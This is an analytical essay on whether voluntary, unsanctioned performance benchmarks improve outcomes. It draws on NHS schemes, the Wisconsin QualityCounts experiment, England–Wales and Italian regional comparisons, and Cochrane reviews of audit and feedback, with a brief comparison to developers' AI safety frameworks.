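# Whether voluntary performance benchmarks work without formal sanctions, in healthcare, industry and AI safety

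## What a voluntary benchmark without sanctions is, and what counts as improvement

A voluntary performance benchmark is a published standard against which organisations agree to measure themselves, although no law or contract obliges them to. Hospitals use such benchmarks for infections and patients' experience, chemical companies for toxic releases, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) for the precautions they take with dangerous systems. In many of these schemes, nobody has the power to fine, close or expel an organisation that performs badly. Supporters hope that measurement and mild embarrassment will be enough to make organisations improve. Sceptics expect members to report their results without changing what they do.

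One example of a voluntary benchmark is the "experience of care improvement self-assessment" from NHS England, the national body that oversees England's National Health Service (NHS). The tool, which NHS England describes as voluntary, is for trusts (the public organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and community services) and independent providers. A trust that uses it forms a review group of clinicians, managers, patients and unpaid carers. The group assesses five areas: leadership, organisational culture, collecting feedback, analysing it and learning from it. Each area has a list of good practices. Some are broad, such as having a board-approved strategy that patients and staff helped to write. Others are specific, such as making sure a patient can find out how to complain within two clicks of the trust's home page. The group then rates the trust on a four-step scale. The top step,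 "excelling", means that the trust meets every indicator and can show how this is leading to improvement. The bottom step, "insufficient progress", means that there is little or no evidence of progress.

If the group settles on the bottom step, the trust writes an improvement plan and decides how to report progress to its own board. Managers may also use the result in talks with their integrated care board, the local NHS body that plans and buys care. NHS England attaches no fine, pay cut or licence condition to the result and does not ask the trust to publish it. It tells users that the exercise "does not assess an organisation's performance". The amount of outside help a trust receives with the exercise depends on its rating in a separate national system, not on its self-assessment. Trusts are not required to complete the exercise.

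In July 2026 the government published a newer set of NHS standards for how trusts treat their staff, covering line management, health and wellbeing, racism, flexible working, violence and sexual safety. Employers assess their own progress against these standards too, but meeting them is not voluntary. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS staff standards* (2026) describes them as "national minimum employment requirements", and *NHS Staff Standards published* (2026), a notice from NHS Employers, the body that represents NHS organisations as employers, confirms that implementation will be mandatory. Trusts can also be penalised for falling short. According to NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Standards FAQs* (2026), answers to the national staff survey produce a score that counts towards each trust's overall national rating, and a score in the bottom quarter can lead NHS England's regional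 teams to mark down their judgement of the trust's leadership. The staff standards are therefore regulation by self-assessment, and their results will provide little evidence of what trusts do when they are free to refuse.

### Voluntary schemes and their neighbours

A benchmark is a defined measure of performance that allows someone to compare organisations with a standard or with each other. Some measures are not good enough for comparing organisations with each other. In the methodology manual for NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, the criteria for a metric include comparability between similar organisations, a clear indication of what good performance is, and a score that stays consistent over time. The experience-of-care tool does poorly on comparability because each review group weighs its own evidence, and what one group calls "achieving" another might call "progressing".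 The tool compares a trust with a standard, but it could hardly support a ranking of trusts.

A scheme is voluntary if an organisation may decline to take part, or leave, without breaking a law or a contract. The definition includes contracts because they can make a standard compulsory without any new statute. For example, NHS Employers notes that the 2026/27 NHS Standard Contract makes a separate standard on preventing violence against staff mandatory.

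A formal sanction is a penalty that an authority has the right to impose for a poor result, such as a fine, a lost licence, a dismissal or a pay cut. A right that nobody has yet used still counts, because managers can be expected to plan around it. Reputational pressure is the harm to an organisation when its peers, staff, customers or the public see it perform badly. It doesn't require any authority, and it can be crude. BBC News' *Best and worst-performing NHS Trusts in England named* reported that the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn, where props hold up the ceilings, came bottom of the government's first national ranking of trusts. Someone who read only the headline could not tell how much of the result was due to the staff and how much to the building.

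With these terms it is possible to separate the voluntary benchmark from four arrangements that people often discuss alongside it.

| Arrangement | May an organisation decline? | What a poor result can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary benchmark | Yes | Reputational pressure, if outsiders see the result |
| Mandatory disclosure | No | Reputational pressure; penalties apply only to a failure to report |
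| Payment for performance | Sometimes | Less money from whoever pays |
| Certification | Usually | No certificate, and the loss of any business that depends on one |
| Regulation | No | Fines, orders, loss of a licence |

The line between voluntary benchmarks and related schemes is not always clear. Certification works much like a voluntary benchmark until large customers or governments refuse to buy from anyone without the certificate, which makes it voluntary in name only. A hospital may be free to join a payment scheme, but once it has joined, the payer can formally sanction it. Mandatory disclosure is the most useful related scheme for research. Because organisations cannot refuse it, it doesn't show who would volunteer, but it can show what publication does when a bad result carries no penalty of its own.

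The ranking that put King's Lynn last is a form of regulation, and its rules show how much a voluntary scheme lacks. The government announced it in September 2025 in a press release, *Landmark NHS league tables launched to drive up standards*. Trusts cannot opt out. Every quarter NHS England scores each trust from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on a set of metrics, takes the average, and sorts trusts into four groups, called segments. A trust in financial deficit can rank no higher than segment 3, however well it treats its patients. NHS England then ranks trusts of the same type, first by segment and then by average score.

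The tables carry rewards and penalties for trusts. Ministers promised the best trusts more autonomy, including the right to reinvest surpluses in equipment and buildings, and warned that senior managers of persistently failing trusts could lose pay. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) allows employers to give the highest-performing leaders a bonus of up to 10%. Under NHS England's current rules, the *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, regional teams may impose support on a trust in trouble, restrict its senior managers' pay and use enforcement powers such as extra licence conditions. The government announcement *Health and Social Care Secretary welcomes large fall in NHS dissatisfaction* (2026) reports that five trusts from the bottom of the tables entered an "intensive recovery programme" in April 2026, with leadership changes and mergers among the possible remedies.

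In the first year, the link to pay was looser than the announcements suggested. Lenaghan (2025), in *Very senior managers pay award for 2025/26*, told trusts that senior managers would miss the annual rise, with some exemptions, if their organisation was in the Recovery Support Programme, an older scheme for the most troubled bodies. She listed 18 trusts and three integrated care boards, all of which had entered the programme by January 2025. The first league table appeared months later, so league position cannot have decided who lost the rise. For the following year, NHS England's *Very senior managers pay award for 2026/27* (2026) advised pay committees to hold back a 3% rise until they knew their trust's ratings and ministers had confirmed the criteria, which were still under review.

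The league tables are therefore a poor test of publicity by itself. If trusts have improved since September 2025, the cause might be the public ranking, the threat of lower pay, the prospect of more freedom, or the extra £26 billion a year that the government says it has put into the service. A voluntary benchmark without sanctions removes some of these rival explanations, but it also removes most of the pressure to improve.

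### From joining to better outcomes

For a voluntary benchmark to improve anything, several things have to happen in order. Organisations join, and somebody measures their performance. The results reach people whose opinion the organisations care about, usually through publication. The organisations then change what they do, and the changes make patients, workers or the public better off. A scheme can fail at any step, and success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next.

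A voluntary benchmark can directly improve a whole sector only as far as its uptake allows, meaning the share of eligible organisations that join and let their results be published. Even among those that join, a score can change when only the paperwork has changed. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* bulletin for the second quarter of 2025/26 describes two changes in league table scores that are not good evidence of a change in care. Birmingham Community Healthcare improved by 0.37 points, a statistically significant change on a scale from 1 to 4, after it submitted full data on urgent community response, which had previously been incomplete. Oxleas, a London trust, worsened by 0.54 points after a change in how it reported certain waits added patients to its list of those waiting more than a year.

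The experience-of-care tool has no publication step, so its effect depends on whether the trust's own board cares about the results. The board may care a great deal, but if it doesn't, nobody outside the trust is likely to notice. As for the last two links, a trust can carry out its plan in full, put the complaints page two clicks from the home page and appoint a director for patients' experience, while patients still wait in corridors. NHS England has partly guarded against this by reserving the top step for trusts that can show improvement, and one indicator requires high scores in national patient surveys. Most of the other indicators concern strategies, processes and reporting lines.

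### Telling improvement from reporting

A real gain in outcomes may have causes other than the scheme. To judge whether the scheme caused it, evaluators need to compare the results with the counterfactual, meaning what the same organisations would have done without the scheme. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators estimate it, usually from similar organisations that did not join.

In an invented example, 100 hospitals join a voluntary benchmark on infections and 100 others of the same size and type do not. Both groups start at 40 infections per 10,000 bed-days. Two years later, the members' rate has fallen to 20, an improvement of 50%, and the organisers announce that their scheme has halved infections. Over the same period, the non-members' rate has fallen to 22, an improvement of 45%.

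If the non-members are a fair guide to what the members would have done anyway, the members' rate would have fallen to 22 without the scheme. The scheme therefore prevented 2 infections per 10,000 bed-days out of the 20 that disappeared, or 5 percentage points out of 50, which is a tenth of the announced gain. An organiser could also correctly describe the same 2 infections as a 9% reduction from the 22 expected without the scheme. Across all 200 hospitals, the benefit is about 1 infection per 10,000 bed-days, because half of them never joined.

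The 5-point estimate assumes that, without the scheme, members would have improved only as much as non-members. But hospitals that volunteer for an infection benchmark are probably the ones that already worry about infections. When a difference that existed before the scheme is mistaken for its result, this is called a selection effect. Suppose the records show that in the two years before the launch, the future members had been improving by 3 percentage points more than the others. If that lead had continued, they would have improved by 48% without the scheme, which would then account for only 2 of the 5 points. The estimate could also be too low. If non-members read the published results and copied the members' methods, the scheme caused some of their 45% improvement too. With rare infections or few hospitals, the gap between 20 and 22 might also be luck. Choosing members at random from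 willing hospitals would remove most of the selection problem, which is why randomised trials provide stronger evidence than before-and-after figures. Organisers of voluntary schemes seldom do this, and evaluators of industry programmes such as 33/50, an American scheme for cutting toxic releases, have had to argue over what the companies would have done anyway.

The non-members' 45% in the example is a general trend, and such trends can be large over short periods. According to NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* summary for the last quarter of 2025/26, the average score across all trusts improved from 2.39 to 2.30 that quarter, and the share of trusts that met their plan for 18-week waits rose from 29% to 65%. NHS England urged caution because performance varies with the season. A trust that joined a voluntary scheme at the start of that quarter and improved by 0.09 points would have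 improved only as much as the average trust.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Any score contains some luck, so an organisation with an unusually bad result will tend to look better next time, whatever it does in between. This can make a scheme look more effective than it is if it recruits poor performers, or if organisations join it after a bad year. In NHS England's league tables, 38 trusts changed segment between the first and second quarters of 2025/26. Six did so because the rule on deficits began or ceased to apply to them, and eight because their average score had changed by more than chance would readily explain. The other 24 moves fell short of NHS England's threshold for a significant change. NHS England does not analyse them as regression to the mean, and some may reflect real changes too small to detect, but a scheme that had advised the trusts that moved up could have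 been credited with their improvement even if it had no effect.

Ranks can also fail to show whether performance has improved. In 2025/26 NHS England divided trusts into segments by quartile, so before the adjustment for deficits a quarter of trusts fell into each segment whether care was getting better or worse. For 2026/27 it has switched to statistical thresholds, partly to make improvement easier to track. A single rank can be very imprecise too. An illustration in NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* process document shows a trust near the top whose uneven results are compatible with any position from 3rd to 90th. It is safer to judge whether a scheme works by comparing its members' levels of performance with those of similar organisations outside it.

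An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. The developer typically chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results itself. Where no law backs the policy, the developer is closer to a trust with a self-assessment worksheet than to a trust in the league tables. It is also much harder than in a hospital scheme to estimate what would have happened without the framework. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they watch one another closely, so there is no large group of unaffected non-members for comparison. A company that delays a release under its framework might have delayed it anyway, for fear of a lawsuit or an angry customer.

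## How published scores can change behaviour when nobody is fined

A low score changes nothing unless somebody reacts to it. When no authority can fine a hospital, the people who might react are its patients, its staff, its managers and their counterparts at other hospitals. A scheme that relies on patients has to reach the public before they choose a hospital, while one that relies on staff can send them the results privately.

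### Who reacts to a score

In *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, Berwick, James and Coye (2003) described two ways that measurement can lead to better care. In the "selection" pathway, patients or other buyers use the scores to choose better hospitals, and the rest have to improve to win them back. In the "change" pathway, doctors and managers see that their care falls short and correct it because they want to do their jobs well. Berwick and colleagues concluded that neither pathway worked reliably, because people who could choose between hospitals lacked the skill, knowledge or motivation to use the data, and hospitals lacked the capacity to change how they worked.

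Selection depends on patients knowing that hospitals differ, finding the figures, understanding them and acting on them. Bevan, Evans and Nuti (2018), in *Reputations count*, found little sign that patients do this, even in New York, where hospitals with unusually good or bad published death rates after heart surgery neither gained nor lost market share. Competition itself may not add much either. The American study *Effect of market competition on hospital performance for heart failure* (2011) found only small differences in quality between more and less competitive areas.

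The change pathway can work without the public, but only if the results reach people who can use them. Florence Nightingale, who compiled death rates to shame the British government into cleaning up army barracks, used to remind herself that "reports are not self executive", according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009). *Quality indicators in surgical oncology*, a review of attempts to compare cancer surgery across hospitals, found that only 22 of 89 studies either fed the results back to those who had supplied the data or used them to improve care. When results do arrive, there may be too many to act on. Physician groups in Wisconsin said they could act on only some of the measures published about them and had to set priorities, according to a summary by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health research foundation.

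Judith Hibbard, a health policy researcher at the University of Oregon, has argued for a third route, reputation. Managers who see their hospital near the bottom of a published table may act because they don't want it to look bad, even if no patient leaves. A bad reputation can make it harder to recruit nurses or raise donations, and it is unpleasant in itself. In England, *Exploring variation in the use of feedback from national clinical audits* found that trust boards step in to protect the trust's reputation when a national audit is about to list one of their services as an outlier. The boards typically question the data first and may then monitor the service more often, but patients benefit only if somebody then changes the care.

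Organisations can also learn from their peers. When scores are published, doctors at a struggling hospital can see which neighbouring hospitals do better and ask them how. The scores also make it harder to claim that nobody could do better with the same money and similar patients.

### A simple decision rule

It is possible to combine these motives in one rule. An organisation improves when

R + L + G > C

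where:

- R is the reputational loss it expects to avoid by improving, which is the chance that people notice a bad score multiplied by the harm if they do. Lost customers, if there are any, count here too.
- L is the value of what it learns from the measurement and from its peers.
- G is the cost of later regulation that it expects to avoid by improving now.
- C is the cost of improving.

The rule has no term for formal sanctions because these schemes have none. Where sanctions exist, they add a term to the left side.

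An invented hospital has a poor record in maternity care, which would cost £400,000 to fix. If local people noticed the record, the hospital would lose £600,000 through lower donations and higher recruitment costs. Copying a neighbour's procedures would save it £90,000 by shortening stays. A new law would cost it £1 million, but because it is one of many hospitals, improving would lower the chance of a law by only one percentage point, which is worth £10,000. The three ways of reporting its score in the table differ only in the chance that people notice: nil for a private report, 10% for an obscure web page and 80% for a ranking in the local newspaper.

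| How the hospital's score appears | R | L | G | Total | Does it spend £400,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to managers | £0 | £90,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 | No |
| Obscure web page | £60,000 | £90,000 | £10,000 | £160,000 | No |
| Ranking in the local newspaper | £480,000 | £90,000 | £10,000 | £580,000 | Yes |

On these numbers, the private report alone would prompt some repairs. If part of the problem could be fixed for £80,000, the hospital would fix it, because that is less than the £100,000 total. Publicity matters for the expensive repairs, and mostly for hospitals near the bottom. For a middling hospital that stood to lose only £150,000 if people noticed its score, the total with the newspaper ranking would be £220,000, which is not enough to make it act.

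The threat of regulation has little effect on this hospital because it is one of many and can rely on the others to prevent a law. In a sector with five members, where each member's conduct might change the chance of a law by 20 percentage points, G would be £200,000.

Managers seldom do this calculation, and some would improve maternity care at a loss because they are ashamed of its quality. The rule also ignores ways to raise a score without improving care. For example, a hospital might spend £20,000 on recording complications differently instead. Even so, researchers can check the rule's predictions that private reports should have some effect, public reports should have more, and the difference should be greatest among the worst performers.

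### The Wisconsin experiment

In the autumn of 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative through which employers around Madison, Wisconsin, buy health care, published *QualityCounts*, a safety report on 24 local hospitals. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) used the report to compare publicity with private feedback. The Alliance took its data from state records of hospital stays and did not need the hospitals to volunteer, so in that respect the report was closer to mandatory disclosure than to a voluntary benchmark.

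*QualityCounts* rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, after adjusting for how ill its patients were. It covered surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity care. It listed the best hospitals at the top of the page in a coloured band and the worst at the bottom. The Alliance had the report inserted in the Madison newspaper, employers sent it to employees' homes, and community groups and libraries handed out copies. Eight hospitals had poor scores in maternity care and three in heart care.

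Hibbard and colleagues randomly assigned Wisconsin's 98 other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. After they dropped seven hospitals with missing or unusable data, 115 remained across the three groups. About nine months after publication, they surveyed chief executives, medical directors and heads of quality improvement. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) presents a two-year follow-up of the hospitals' results.

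| Result | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Poor scorers in maternity care that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Poor scorers in maternity care that still scored worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Slightly under two-thirds of 12 |

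The most striking figures concern bleeding after birth, which hospitals regarded as a major cause of low maternity scores. Most hospitals that received a private report did nothing specific about the bleeding, although they knew as much about their own results as the hospitals in the newspaper did. The hospitals reported their own activities, but the later scores come from patients' records and show the same pattern. Among the hospitals in the public report, those whose maternity rating rose had reported an average of 5.7 activities, compared with 2.6 for those whose rating stayed the same. Some poor scorers would have improved by chance, but chance should have helped those in the other two groups just as much.

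Respondents from hospitals named in *QualityCounts* gave its validity an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 from those at hospitals with a private report. Within the public group, the hospitals with the worst maternity scores had the lowest opinion of the data, but they still improved.

#### Market share and reputation

Managers of the named hospitals expected the report to help or hurt their public image, depending on their score, but not to affect their market share. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays among people covered by the Alliance, from a year before publication to a year after, and, as the managers had expected, found no movement away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones. This result may be partly local, because more than 85% of doctors in the area worked in groups tied to a particular hospital, so a patient who wanted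 a different hospital usually had to find a different doctor too.

The report affected what people thought. Before publication, 40% of those interviewed could correctly name a lower-rated hospital. Shortly afterwards, 63% of people who had come across the report could. Very few used it to choose or recommend a hospital (4% at first, and 10% over the two years), but almost half discussed it with someone during that time. After two years, the share who could name a lower-rated hospital had fallen to 46%. That was still higher than among people who had never come across the report, but only six points above the level before publication. The hospitals may have stayed embarrassed after many people had forgotten which ones were rated lower.

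#### How far chance decided the groups

The Wisconsin study, which writers on public reporting often call a controlled experiment, was only partly randomised. The hospitals that appeared in the newspaper were those in the Alliance's area, and the others were randomly assigned to receive a private report or nothing. An organised group of employers had already been pressing for better care in the Alliance's area, which may have made hospitals there more responsive. The comparison that matters most for publicity is therefore open to a selection effect, although the study's comparison between private feedback and no feedback is better controlled.

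Hibbard and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups at the start, although with so few hospitals they could have missed some. Only 5% of the public-report hospitals started out better than expected in maternity care, against 21% and 26% in the other groups, so the public-report hospitals had more room to improve. However, all three groups reported focusing most of their improvement work on similar areas, namely pain control, restraints and fall prevention. If the Madison hospitals had simply been keener on quality, they would probably have stood out in areas beyond those the Alliance had reported on.

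The two-year result also depends on the analysis. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and for how much scores varied, hospitals with public and private reports both improved significantly more than those with no report, and there was no significant difference between public and private. This was because the rating of one large regional hospital in the public group had fallen. Without that hospital, the public group again improved most, followed by the private group and then the no-report group. But excluding a hospital after seeing its result is weak grounds for concluding that public reports work better. The evidence that publicity prompted more activity is stronger than the evidence that it produced better outcomes than a private report, and private feedback also had some effect.

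Not every report card worked as well as *QualityCounts*. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied eleven American communities where employers had created report cards for local hospitals and found that the effects varied greatly. The report cards had less effect where employers and hospitals fought over the goals, the methods and whether to publish at all.

### What makes a report hurt

Hibbard's explanation for the uneven record of public reporting is that most reports are too dull or too obscure to threaten anyone's reputation. Bevan and Hamblin summarise her requirements for a report that can:

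- it ranks the organisations
- its publishers distribute it widely
- the public can easily see who is doing well and who is doing badly
- later reports will show whether each organisation has improved.

Wide distribution and a clear ranking make people more likely to notice a bad score. Future reports let an organisation recover some of its lost reputation by improving. The NHS self-assessment of patients' experience, which each trust completes in private, meets none of the four requirements.

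The requirements are plausible, but the Wisconsin experiment did not test them separately. *QualityCounts* met all of them, and no group of hospitals received, for example, a widely distributed report without a ranking. Hibbard and colleagues wrote that the need for a clear ranking might require more research. They also expected hospitals to resist this feature most.

In 2002 the hospitals expected another report within about two years, and three-quarters of those with poor maternity scores thought they would do better in it. The Alliance never published one. Expecting another report may have been enough to make the hospitals try to improve, but it would probably not be enough a second time.

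### England and Wales

The largest test of the reputation account was an unplanned result of the United Kingdom devolving health policy to its constituent countries in 1999. *Naming and shaming*, a study of waiting times in England and Wales, reports that the two countries had similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001, and that the main difference afterwards was how they treated hospitals that missed their targets.

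England gave each hospital trust between zero and three stars every year from 2001 to 2005. The rating depended mostly on a few key targets, chiefly for waiting times, and partly on a longer list of other indicators. The system met all of Hibbard's requirements. In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 trusts with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 *The Sun*, a mass-market newspaper, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of nine zero-rated hospitals. Staff who had no part in setting waiting lists suffered too. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

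Wales also had targets for waiting times, but they were among more than 100 targets in 2003–04, and managers were unsure which ones mattered. The Welsh government published no ranking and tolerated breaches. Many managers believed hospitals that missed their targets would receive extra money.

By 2002, waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE, the London university where Bevan studied the comparison. England cut its official maximum wait for hospital admission from 78 weeks in 2001–02 to 26 weeks by the end of 2005, while the Welsh target in 2005 was still 78. More than 7,000 Welsh patients, in a country of about three million, had been waiting longer than 18 months. Bevan and colleagues compare this with 37 English patients who had waited more than 17 weeks for admission in 2004, but that figure is hard to reconcile with an English target that still allowed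 nine months that year. The other figures are strong enough evidence without it.

Scotland, which set targets without ranking its hospitals, provides a second comparison. Carol Propper and her co-authors used it to estimate what would have happened in England without the new regime. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from OHE, a London health economics research body, reports that they compared the change in waits in each country and concluded that the English policy had shortened waits in England.

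Ambulance services followed the same pattern. England and Wales both set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin found that three English services met the target in 2000–01, before star ratings covered them, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05, although some appear to have manipulated their response times. The Welsh service missed the target, and the Welsh government responded by lowering its interim goal to 65% and then to 60%.

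These comparisons are good evidence that England's regime cut waiting times faster than its neighbours' did, but weaker evidence that reputation was the cause. England's hospitals got clearer targets, an annual public ranking and chief executives who feared for their jobs at about the same time. Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge that the threat to jobs may explain part of the effect, and that separating it from reputational damage would take more research.

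### Tuscany, Marche and Lombardy

Italy's regions run their own health services with mostly national money, so they too can be compared. Bevan and colleagues compared three regions with very different methods. Their main measure is the share of patients with a broken hip who have surgery within two days. Prompt surgery matters for recovery and requires a hospital's departments to work well together.

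Tuscany began to compare its 12 local health authorities in 2006, using a system designed by the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. Each authority receives a score from 1 to 5 on many indicators, which appear as coloured points on a dartboard-style chart, with better results closer to the centre. Managers and senior clinicians helped develop the indicators and met every six months to discuss them. From December 2007, the region put the results online.

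In 2008, Marche joined a voluntary network of Italian regions that use the Tuscan indicators. It did not publish the results and made little use of them. Of the cases here, Marche is the closest to a voluntary benchmark that produces only reports.

Lombardy relied on patients' freedom to choose between public and private hospitals. In 2012 it began paying hospitals for performance without publishing how they compared. It made the data public from 2014 and joined the network in 2015.

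| Region | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 | 2015 | Change, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuscany | 45% | – | – | 70% | +25 points |
| Marche | 52% | – | – | 57% | +5 points |
| Lombardy | 36% | 39% | 47% | 57% | +21 points |

The dashes mark years for which Bevan and colleagues give no figure in their text, although they note that Tuscany overtook Marche in 2011. Tuscany was below 30% in 2006, so it gained at least 15 points in two years, and for most of that time its results were not yet online. Internal comparison, regular meetings and pressure from the region probably account for some of the early gain. A low starting point may also have made improvement easier, but that cannot explain why Tuscany later passed Marche and finished 13 points ahead.

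There are reasons to be careful with these figures. They cover only three regions and one indicator out of many, the hip-fracture rate, and Nuti works at the Sant'Anna School, whose laboratory designed the Tuscan system. Tuscany also did very well on a broader set of measures that the Italian health ministry uses to check whether each region provides essential care, and it ranked first in the country from 2013 to 2015. But Marche, which started last of the three, caught up with Lombardy on those measures by 2014. The ministry requires every region to reach a minimum score on them, and they were the measures Marche's managers watched, so Marche could evidently improve when a result had consequences.

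### Shaming the worst or competing with peers

The English and Tuscan systems put pressure on reputations in different ways. In England, a star rating gave a whole hospital a single grade, which was published nationally. The shame fell mainly on the trusts with the lowest grades. Michael Barber, who ran the prime minister's delivery unit at the time, thought such pressure could take a service from awful to adequate but could not make it excellent. The regime was also politically damaging. Bevan and colleagues concluded that it could not last, and cited research that found no increase in public support for the government from the improvements.

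Tuscany gave no authority an overall rank. An authority could be green for vaccination and red for hip fractures, so nearly everyone had a result to be proud of and one to ask a neighbour about. The opinions that mattered most were those of colleagues they would meet again in six months. This approach is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's demand for a clear ranking of top and bottom performers. Such a ranking may be necessary in reports that have to get a busy public's attention, but matter less when the readers are professionals who understand the indicators and know each other.

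In the decision rule, shaming mostly increases R, and only for the worst performers. Competition among peers increases R by less, but for everyone, and it also increases L because better performers are available to explain what they did. Bevan and colleagues recommend using both, with a simple public ranking for organisations that are failing outright and regional comparison on many measures for the rest.

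Zambia is an example of peer comparison between countries. The Millennium Development Goals, a set of United Nations targets for 2015, included a large cut in maternal deaths, with no fine for countries that missed it. Alice Evans, who co-wrote *Reputations count*, interviewed and observed officials in Zambia's health ministry about how priorities had changed. The officials brought up the goals without being asked. Seeing other African countries make progress had persuaded many of them that maternal deaths were avoidable, and they disliked being behind. "No, Zimbabwe can't do better than us!" one coordinator told her. At provincial meetings, district health officers dreaded being at the bottom of the table, partly out of embarrassment and partly out of worry about their careers.

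Zambia's maternal mortality ratio, the number of mothers who die for every 100,000 live births, fell from 541 in 2000 to 372 in 2005, 262 in 2010 and 224 in 2015. The timing casts doubt on the idea that international comparison caused the decline. The ratio fell by 31% between 2000 and 2005, but Bevan and colleagues report that in the early 2000s the same international data got little attention in national planning meetings, because donors cared more about malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. Most of the policies they cite as signs that maternal mortality had become a priority date from 2007 or later, when the decline was no faster. Other African countries faced the same publicity and improved less. The interviews are good evidence that comparison changed officials' priorities, but much weaker evidence that it reduced maternal deaths.

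### Were sanctions doing the work?

However, the two most successful public systems did have formal sanctions. In England, chief executives lost their jobs. The Tuscan system began as a way for the region to decide its chief executives' performance-related pay, and the targets linked to that pay were published online with the results. Bevan and colleagues describe the rewards and sanctions in their cases as reputational rather than monetary, which is hard to reconcile with their account of Tuscany. A chief executive who speeds up hip operations may want colleagues' respect, a bonus, or both.

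It helps to sort the cases by whether pay or jobs were at stake and whether the results were public.

| Case | Pay or jobs at stake? | Results public? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | No | No ranking | Long waits persisted |
| Marche, 2008–2015 | No | No | Prompt hip operations rose from 52% to 57% |
| Lombardy, 2011–2014 | Yes, from 2012 | No | Rose from 39% to 47% |
| Lombardy, 2014–2015 | Yes | Yes | Rose from 47% to 57% |
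| Tuscany, 2008–2015 | Yes | Yes | Rose from 45% to 70% |
| England | Yes | Yes | Long waits fell sharply |
| Wisconsin | No | Yes | 7 of 8 poor maternity scorers left the lowest category |

Lombardy is the most informative European case because it made its changes one at a time. Before the payments, its rate rose by about one point a year. With payments but no publicity, it rose by a little under three points a year, which Bevan and colleagues call a small impact, although it is well above the earlier pace. In the year after the data became public, it rose by ten points. The faster rise after publication suggests that money was not the whole explanation.

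A ten-point change in one region in one year could have other causes, however. Hospitals may have needed two years to reorganise their operating theatres in response to the payments. Lombardy was also moving towards a wider reform, which became law in December 2015, and managers may have expected it. Bevan and colleagues also do not report that the payments stopped when publication began. The Lombardy case therefore suggests that publicity can add to the effect of money, but it cannot show what publicity would have achieved alone.

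Wisconsin is the only case in the table where results were public and nobody's pay or job officially depended on them. The Alliance, which published the results, bought care from all the hospitals it rated, so managers might have worried about their next contract. But it represented only about 7.5% of the commercially insured people in the area, and the managers told Hibbard and colleagues that they did not expect to lose market share. Fear of losing the Alliance's business is therefore unlikely to explain much of what they did. The case for reputation without sanctions depends heavily on these 24 hospitals, whose results appeared in the newspaper because of their location rather than through random assignment.

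## What trials and reviews find in healthcare

Wisconsin's 24 hospitals are too few to settle whether measurement improves care, but researchers elsewhere have run hundreds of randomised trials in which doctors privately received figures on their own work. Far fewer studies have followed hospitals whose results were made public. The average gains are small, and in several of the best-known schemes, much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

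### Private feedback

"Audit and feedback" is the medical name for measuring clinicians' work against a standard and telling them the result. The largest body of evidence on it is *Audit and feedback*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. The 2025 edition, by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, covers 292 randomised trials. In most of them, doctors received the feedback, usually about prescribing or ordering tests.

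In 177 of these trials, researchers compared feedback with no feedback and counted how often clinicians followed the standard. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, which would, for example, raise the number of patients receiving the right drug from 60 in 100 to about 63. In about a quarter of cases feedback made no difference or did slight harm, and in another quarter the gain exceeded 8.6 points.

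Ivers and colleagues also calculated a weighted mean of 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 4.1 to 8.2. The mean is higher than the median, probably partly because a few very large gains raise a mean but not a median. Ivers and colleagues rate the certainty of the mean as moderate, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

Adding more trials has lowered the estimated median gain. According to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, an earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials found a median gain of 4.3 points, with the middle half of results between 0.5 and 16 points. Many of those trials tested weak forms of feedback. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* analysed 62 of them and found that 47% gave feedback only once and 61% included neither an explicit goal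 nor an action plan.

The gains tended to be larger where clinicians started from a low level and also received other help, such as training or reminders. Feedback also seemed to work better when it came with an action plan, involved a colleague the recipients knew, and compared them with top performers. Comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. These patterns come mostly from comparing one trial with another, so they may reflect other differences between the trials. The finding on repeated feedback, for example, reversed between reviews. It was associated with larger gains in the earlier review and smaller ones in the 2025 edition.

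The trials resemble a voluntary benchmark that compares its members but keeps their results private. However, most trials tried to change doctors' habits, while a benchmark usually measures an organisation. Ivers and colleagues found larger effects when feedback covered an individual's own work than when it covered a team's. Sending a hospital its overall score, without training or a plan, might therefore improve performance by less than 2.7 points.

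### Public reporting

There is no comparable median for the effect of publicity. Another Cochrane review, *Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare consumers and providers* (Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues, 2018), found only 12 studies that met its criteria, four of them randomised trials. Together they covered more than 7,570 providers and 3.3 million clinical encounters, but differed too much in setting and method for the reviewers to combine their results.

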